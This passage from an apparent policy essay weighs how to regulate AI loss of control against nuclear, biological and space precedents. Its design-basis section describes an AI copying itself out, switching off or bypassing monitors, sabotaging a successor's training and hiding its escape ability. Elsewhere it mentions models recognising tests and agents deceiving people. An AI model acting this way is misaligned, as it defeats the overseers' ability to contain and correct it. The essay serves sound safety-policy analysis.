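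The moral case for a strict limit doesn't depend on the history. In Häggström (2025), *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, a taxi driver offers to save five minutes by jumping a rising drawbridge, at a 1% risk of killing the passenger and two close relatives. Any sane passenger would refuse, and people exposed to a comparable risk from AI have had no chance to. The passenger's choice is easy because the gain is only five minutes, whereas supporters of rapid AI development expect large benefits, such as new medicines. But the example still shows why a developer's own willingness to take the risk is not enough.

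### The calculation behind the "Compton constant"

Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wants companies to calculate the probability that they will lose control of a superintelligent system. "It's not enough to say 'we feel good about it'," he said, as quoted by PC Gamer. Engels, Tegmark and colleagues call this probability the Compton constant, after the physicist Arthur Compton, a leader of the wartime project to build the atomic bomb.

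They add that the danger accumulates if companies take the same risk repeatedly. Let *p* be the chance of losing control each time and τ the interval between attempts. The chance of having kept control falls to one half after:

t½ = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With one attempt a year, a 10% risk per attempt gives a half-life of 6.6 years and a 1% risk gives 69 years. At Russell's limit of one in 100 million, the half-life would be 69 million years.

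Tegmark has put the probability that a highly advanced AI would pose an existential threat at 90%, according to The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025). The paper he co-wrote gives no estimate for a real system. It reports simulated games in which weaker AI models supervised stronger ones. At one chosen gap in ability, supervision failed between 48% and 91% of the time, depending on the game. The paper describes these games as simplified, so the results can't support a forecast of 90%.

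The name refers to a fear from the 1940s. Edward Teller, a physicist on the bomb project, worried that an atomic explosion might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If fusion released heat faster than the hot air lost it, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Teller and his colleagues Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin summarised the answer in a 1946 report, a year after the first bomb test.

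They compared how fast fusion would release energy with how fast that energy would be lost as radiation. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger, such as a reaction whenever two nuclei touched. Losses still exceeded gains at every temperature. Today I Found Out's *Is It Really Possible for a Nuke to Ignite the Atmosphere?* quotes their one worry, that the ratio of losses to gains fell to about 1.6 at very high temperatures. But no bomb then under consideration could heat enough air to such temperatures. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes the report's conclusion that in a much bigger explosion, a further loss of energy would stop the reaction.

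The report contains no probability. *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) traces the famous number to an interview that Compton gave the novelist Pearl Buck. Buck reported in 1959 that Compton would have stopped the test if the chance of catastrophe had exceeded three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. In 2000 Kent asked Hans Bethe, who had led the project's theoretical division, about the number. Bethe suggested, through an intermediary, that Compton had made it up "off the top of his head", and thought it far too large.

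Later writers disagree about the number. Engels and colleagues give three in 100,000, while Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives one in three million, which is 90 times smaller.

This history supports only part of Tegmark's demand. The physicists investigated the danger before the test and took pessimistic assumptions seriously, but they were reassured because they understood the mechanism. In a 1946 article, Bethe explained that the calculation needed no assumptions "going beyond the range of well explored phenomena". He later insisted that ignition was impossible and not merely improbable, according to Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*. AI researchers have no comparable theory that would let them rule out a loss of control or calculate its probability.

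Predictions based on well-understood physics can still be wrong if they leave something out. In 1954 the United States tested its first deliverable hydrogen bomb, expecting a yield of six megatons. The yield was 15 megatons, according to a caption in a reprint of Bethe's 1950 article on the hydrogen bomb. The designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute almost nothing to the yield.

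Kent draws the more useful lesson that society should agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, with advice from experts who have no stake in it. When physicists reviewed the Brookhaven collider, their first draft described "a comfortable margin of error", although one of their calculated upper limits on the risk was about one in 10,000. They withdrew such remarks after Kent objected. Kent argued that consistency with ordinary radiation policy would require a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ per year, ten million times stricter than the one Russell suggests for AI. The gap between these two limits suggests that agreeing on a number would be hard, and that AI developers shouldn't choose it.

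### Are the numbers good enough for policy?

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should ignore such probabilities. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash by counting past crashes, but nothing in the past closely resembles losing control of a superintelligent system. Astronomers can estimate the frequency of enormous asteroid impacts that nobody has seen, because they have observed thousands of small ones and understand how size relates to frequency. Narayanan and Kapoor find no such relationship for AI.

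That leaves personal judgement, and forecasters' judgements differ widely. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, a quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction by 2100 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it at least 100 times lower.

A forecaster's good record on other questions is little evidence that their estimates of very rare risks are accurate. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, except that one never gives a figure below 1%. That forecaster would overstate a one-in-a-million risk by a factor of 10,000. Ordinary scoring would hardly penalise this, because such rare events contribute so little to the total score. They calculate that showing with 95% confidence which forecaster was better would take about 100 million forecasts under one common scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

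They connect this to legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state shouldn't limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. A government that banned the open release of AI models would have to justify the loss to the people and companies that benefit from those models. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible, and oppose restrictions on AI development. In a 2025 essay, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, they develop this into a strategy of resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm. Better defences against cyberattacks, for example, help whether the attacker is a criminal or a runaway program.

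Their criticism is strong against a numerical limit on extinction risk, because nobody could show that a developer had met it, but it is much weaker against binding duties in general. The rule that a reactor must survive the break of its largest pipe doesn't depend on how likely the break is, and states adopted the duty to protect Earth from extraterrestrial matter without estimating the chance of harm. As a reader objected beneath the essay, if nobody can estimate the risk reliably, it is also hard for them to be confident that restrictions would increase it. Resilience helps only while people can still recover.

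### Disclosure and testing first

In their report for California's governor, Bommasani and colleagues take a third position, which they summarise as "trust but verify". They recommend requiring developers to publish information about their models' safety, protecting employees who report dangers, giving outside evaluators legal protection, and collecting reports of harm after release. These measures would produce some of the evidence that lawmakers lack. They also want governments to be able to revise the thresholds that decide which models a law covers and, if necessary, replace the measurements behind them. SB 53, which California adopted three months later, includes several of these measures.

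Bommasani and colleagues support the approach with cases in which companies knew more than the public. In 1968 a report commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned that carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil scientists later modelled future warming with 63–83% accuracy while the company publicly stressed the uncertainty. They argue that independent assessment could have given policymakers better evidence earlier, but they don't assume that AI companies have the same motives.

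Another of their examples supports acting early more than waiting. In 1988 a student released a program meant to count the computers on the internet. It copied itself out of control and compromised 5–10% of them within a day. Researchers had known about the underlying weaknesses for years, but policymakers responded to individual incidents and left the basic design alone. By the time the internet became commercial, the flaws were very hard to remove.

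The California report takes no position on particular bills and doesn't specify what evidence should trigger a stricter duty. A government could follow its advice and collect incident reports for years without deciding how many, or which kinds, should trigger that duty.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) warns that governments can systematically neglect some risks if they set too high a standard of evidence. Opponents of regulation used calls for evidence to delay action on tobacco in the 1960s and fossil fuels in the 1980s. Authorities can also cause the lack of evidence themselves, as the Atomic Energy Commission did by neglecting tests of emergency cooling.

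Casper and colleagues still consider evidence irreplaceable. They want the first rules to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and they propose 15 goals for doing so. This first step is largely the same as the California report's. It is harder to decide what a government should do if the evidence is still unclear when a much more capable system is ready.

### Trying to write a design-basis accident for AI

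The reactor method might avoid part of this dispute, because regulators can impose its test without estimating how likely the accident is. Suppose a regulator tried to write such a test for a company that uses an unreleased AI system to write code on the company's own computers.

| Entry | Reactor | AI system | Can a regulator fill it in today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiating event | The largest cooling pipe breaks | The system tries to copy itself to an outside server | Yes, but not as a proven worst case |
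| Additional failure | One important pump or generator doesn't work | The monitor that should notice the attempt doesn't work | Yes, but other safeguards might fail with it |
| Accident model | A simulation of the water, steam and fuel | Staged escape attempts | Partly |
| Acceptance criterion | Cladding stays below 2,200°F, among other limits | The copy doesn't get out, or operators stop it in time | For an escape, but not for permanent loss of control |

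The **initiating event** is easy to name, because the regulator can assume an escape attempt without settling whether training is likely to produce a system that would make one. But although engineers can identify the largest pipe in a reactor, nobody can identify the cleverest escape plan available to a system that may be more capable than its testers.

The regulator would also need other events, such as a system sabotaging the training of its successor. Passive loss of control doesn't fit the method, because it is gradual and no single event starts it.

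For the additional failure, the regulator could assume that the monitoring system is switched off. The company would then have to rely on its remaining safeguards, such as limits on outgoing data and a rule that two employees must approve any access to the model's weights. But unlike a broken pipe, which can't select which pump will fail, a capable AI system could look for the weakest safeguard or disable several at once.

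Nuclear security rules may be a better guide to AI loss of control than rules on reactor accidents, because they assume an intelligent opponent. The NRC requires plant operators to defend against a "design basis threat", a postulated group of armed attackers who may have help from an insider. In 2005 Congress required mock attacks on each plant at least once every three years. However, regulators have a fair idea of what human attackers can do, and they may not have one for AI systems.

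The **accident model** is a bigger problem. Reactor engineers can calculate how fast uncovered fuel heats up, but no equation predicts what an AI system will try. The company could instead test how often the system escapes when instructed to, as AISI has done in simulated sandboxes. The results are informative only if the system performs as well as it can, and they may not hold for the next version. Researchers have outlined how a developer could argue that its safeguards would contain a hostile system, but nobody has demonstrated a complete argument, according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026).

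A regulator could write an acceptance criterion for the early stages. It might require, hypothetically, that no more than one staged attempt in 1,000 gets the weights out while the monitor is off. About 3,000 varied attempts without a success would show with 95% confidence that the requirement is met, but 3,000 repetitions of the same method would show very little. Another criterion could limit how long operators take to find and stop every copy.

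Neither criterion would be set at the point where catastrophe begins. The limit on cladding temperature is tied to a known kind of damage, but nobody knows how many copies of a system would have to escape, or for how long, before people could no longer regain control. A regulator could write a useful containment test today, but passing it would not show that permanent loss of control was impossible or even very unlikely.

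### Mechanism, containment and limits

The most basic difference between AI loss of control and a reactor accident is that AI loss of control has no agreed mechanism. The best argument for acting anyway is that governments have acted on less evidence. They adopted planetary protection rules even though nobody has observed any step in a Martian contamination, whereas AI agents have already deceived people and gone beyond the limits of a test. Recombinant DNA in 1975 is the closest precedent, because scientists could list the steps to disaster and test several of them separately. Their results mostly made the danger seem smaller. The evidence on AI is more mixed, since the newest models seem to cheat less on complex tasks but have become harder to monitor.

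AI also lacks a physical boundary like a containment building. A reactor can do its job while sealed, but an AI agent is useful largely because it can send messages, run programs and change things on other computers. AISI's agents could reach outsiders in July 2026 because they had internet access.

The reply is that a new AI system does have a boundary before release. Its weights sit on a limited number of computers, and the developer can restrict what leaves them. The largest models also need many specialised chips, so a stolen or escaped copy could not run on an ordinary laptop. This resembles biological containment that uses bacteria weakened so they cannot survive outside the laboratory, and it too could fail in unforeseen ways. A copy might rent or steal computing power, and smaller models keep becoming more capable.

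AI is less unusual in lacking a measured safety limit. US authorities licensed reactors largely on judgement for years before they set the 1974 limits for emergency cooling. NASA's rules for samples from Mars are the closest precedent here, since they rely on independent reviewers instead of a fixed number. Reviewers of AI systems could also face pressure over cost and schedule.

### When the subject can recognise the test

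Bommasani and colleagues warn that evaluations could underestimate harm because models can often detect that they are being evaluated. None of the four regimes had to deal with this in the thing being tested. A pipe behaves the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, although the people running a laboratory or power station may behave better during an inspection.

Car regulation is a closer comparison. In 2015 US authorities revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to detect laboratory emissions tests and pollute less during them. European regulators later added tests on real roads. AI regulators could similarly require monitoring during ordinary use. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that current rules concentrate too much on how systems are built and how they perform in tests, and too little on how they behave afterwards.

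Monitoring after release may come too late if the first serious failure could be irreversible. Developers can start earlier by examining how a system behaves in their own daily work, where tasks are less likely to look like tests. They can also test whether the safeguards would stop an escape, as in the staged escapes, rather than whether the system would attempt one. Testing the safeguards reduces the problem but doesn't remove it, because a system might conceal its ability to escape as well as its willingness.

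### Rules that fall behind

Reactor designs stay in use for decades, but a new AI model may replace the last within months. METR estimates that AI's time horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. The NRC's commissioners spent eight years on a draft rule on cladding, which is long enough for more than 26 doublings at that rate.

Recombinant DNA is again the most encouraging precedent. Once NIH had a procedure for amendments, it changed its rules about every three months. An AI agency working at that speed could revise its rules roughly once per doubling. However, NIH was mostly relaxing its rules, which pleased the scientists who had to follow them. An AI agency might have to tighten its rules at the same pace, against the wishes of wealthy companies.

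Legislators can also write duties that stay current for longer. A rule based on the amount of computing used in training soon becomes outdated, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance with less. A requirement that developers contain whatever system they have built would apply to later models without amendment, though the tests for compliance would still need updating.

### Rivalry and the cost of restraint

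Russell believes the heads of the main AI companies would like to slow down but can't do so alone, because competitors would overtake them and investors would replace them (Fortune, 2026). Critics of regulation can make the same argument about countries, since strict American rules might simply help China.

Rivalry between companies in one country is a reason for a binding duty, because a law can slow all of them at once. Paul Berg and other biologists paused voluntarily in 1974, but they had much less money at stake than AI companies do, and NIH could later enforce restraint across most of the field through its grants. AI companies can raise their own money, so conditions on government grants would have little effect on them. Reactor licensing is a closer model because it binds private companies directly.

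Rivalry between countries is harder to answer. Klyman and Piliero (2024), in *AI and the A-bomb*, point out that the United States shared technology with the Soviet Union for locking nuclear weapons against unauthorised use, because each side was safer if the other had it. Sharing methods for keeping AI under control might also make both sides safer. They also suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, which makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. In July 2026, Democracy Now! reported that over 1,100 scientists and senior employees at leading AI firms had gone further, asking the US government to back international efforts to "deliberately pace" the most advanced systems.

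How much harm a binding rule does depends on what it requires. Stopping development could delay valuable medical or scientific work, much as closing reactors increased deaths from cold and pollution. Requiring developers to contain and test a system before using it would do far less harm, unless the tests took so long that they amounted to a ban.

### Copies that nobody can recall

Software is easy to copy, which Klyman and Piliero consider one of the main differences between AI and nuclear technology. Intelligence agencies can notice reactors, fuel and centrifuges crossing a border, but someone can send an AI model anywhere as a file. Once a developer has published a model's weights, others can cheaply remove its safeguards, and nobody can reliably recall every copy.

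Engineered pathogens are the closest precedent for AI loss of control. They can multiply after an escape, and anyone with the necessary skill may be able to follow a published method. The clearest response comes from planetary protection, which imposes the strictest duty before the irreversible step. A spacecraft must not bring a Martian sample to Earth if the sample's containment appears to have failed. Similarly, a rule could forbid developers to publish model weights until they have completed the required tests.

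Governments can also restrict the supply of advanced chips, which developers need in large numbers to train the most capable models. Pathogen regulators have no comparable means of control. Klyman and Piliero estimate that the United States and China control more than two-thirds of the world's supply of such computing power, but they note that Nvidia, the leading chip designer, repeatedly found ways around American export controls. Chip controls also do little about a model that someone has already trained and copied.

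### Who holds the evidence

The Atomic Energy Commission owned laboratories and had built reactors itself, so its staff could check many of a company's claims. AI regulators are less able to do this. In 2023 companies produced 51 notable machine-learning models and governments produced two, according to Klyman and Piliero. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) describes the danger of "information capture", in which companies gain control over a regulator's decisions through the volume and complexity of the information they supply.

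Reactor regulation is still the closest precedent, because applicants have always done most of the safety analysis. The NRC responded by paying for independent experiments through its research office. AISI has begun to fill this role for AI, though it relies on companies to provide their models voluntarily.

Expertise alone may not be enough for a regulator to enforce rules against very large companies. In their ranking of US agencies, Anderson-Samways and colleagues placed the NRC at the 88th percentile for staff expertise but only the 48th for enforcement against powerful firms, which they measured by large fines. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, ranked first for enforcement. Fines are an imperfect measure, since the NRC can also shut down a plant. An AI agency may still learn more about confronting rich companies from financial regulators than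 from any of the four regimes.

### Where AI is easier to regulate

AI developers' strongest advantage is that they can test the actual system. Engineers had to study emergency cooling in a much smaller reactor, and nobody can test a whole mirror bacterium without creating it. An AI company can run the same model thousands of times in slightly different conditions, then restore it to its original state. It can also record every action an agent takes on its computers, whereas an infected laboratory worker may not know that anything has escaped.

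Smaller accidents are also easier to learn from in AI than in nuclear power. The nuclear industry had operated for decades before the Three Mile Island accident, which ruined a reactor. AI agents have already caused several precursor events in which investigators found little or no lasting harm. Regulators could require companies to report more of these events than current laws do, much as airlines report near misses.

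A developer can also withdraw a model that runs only on computers it controls. In June 2026, after the White House restricted foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, the company shut both down entirely, according to AInauten's summary of Russell's article. No authority could recall an engineered microbe so quickly. The shutdown worked because the models were still under Anthropic's control, so it does not show whether a company could stop a system that had already copied itself elsewhere.
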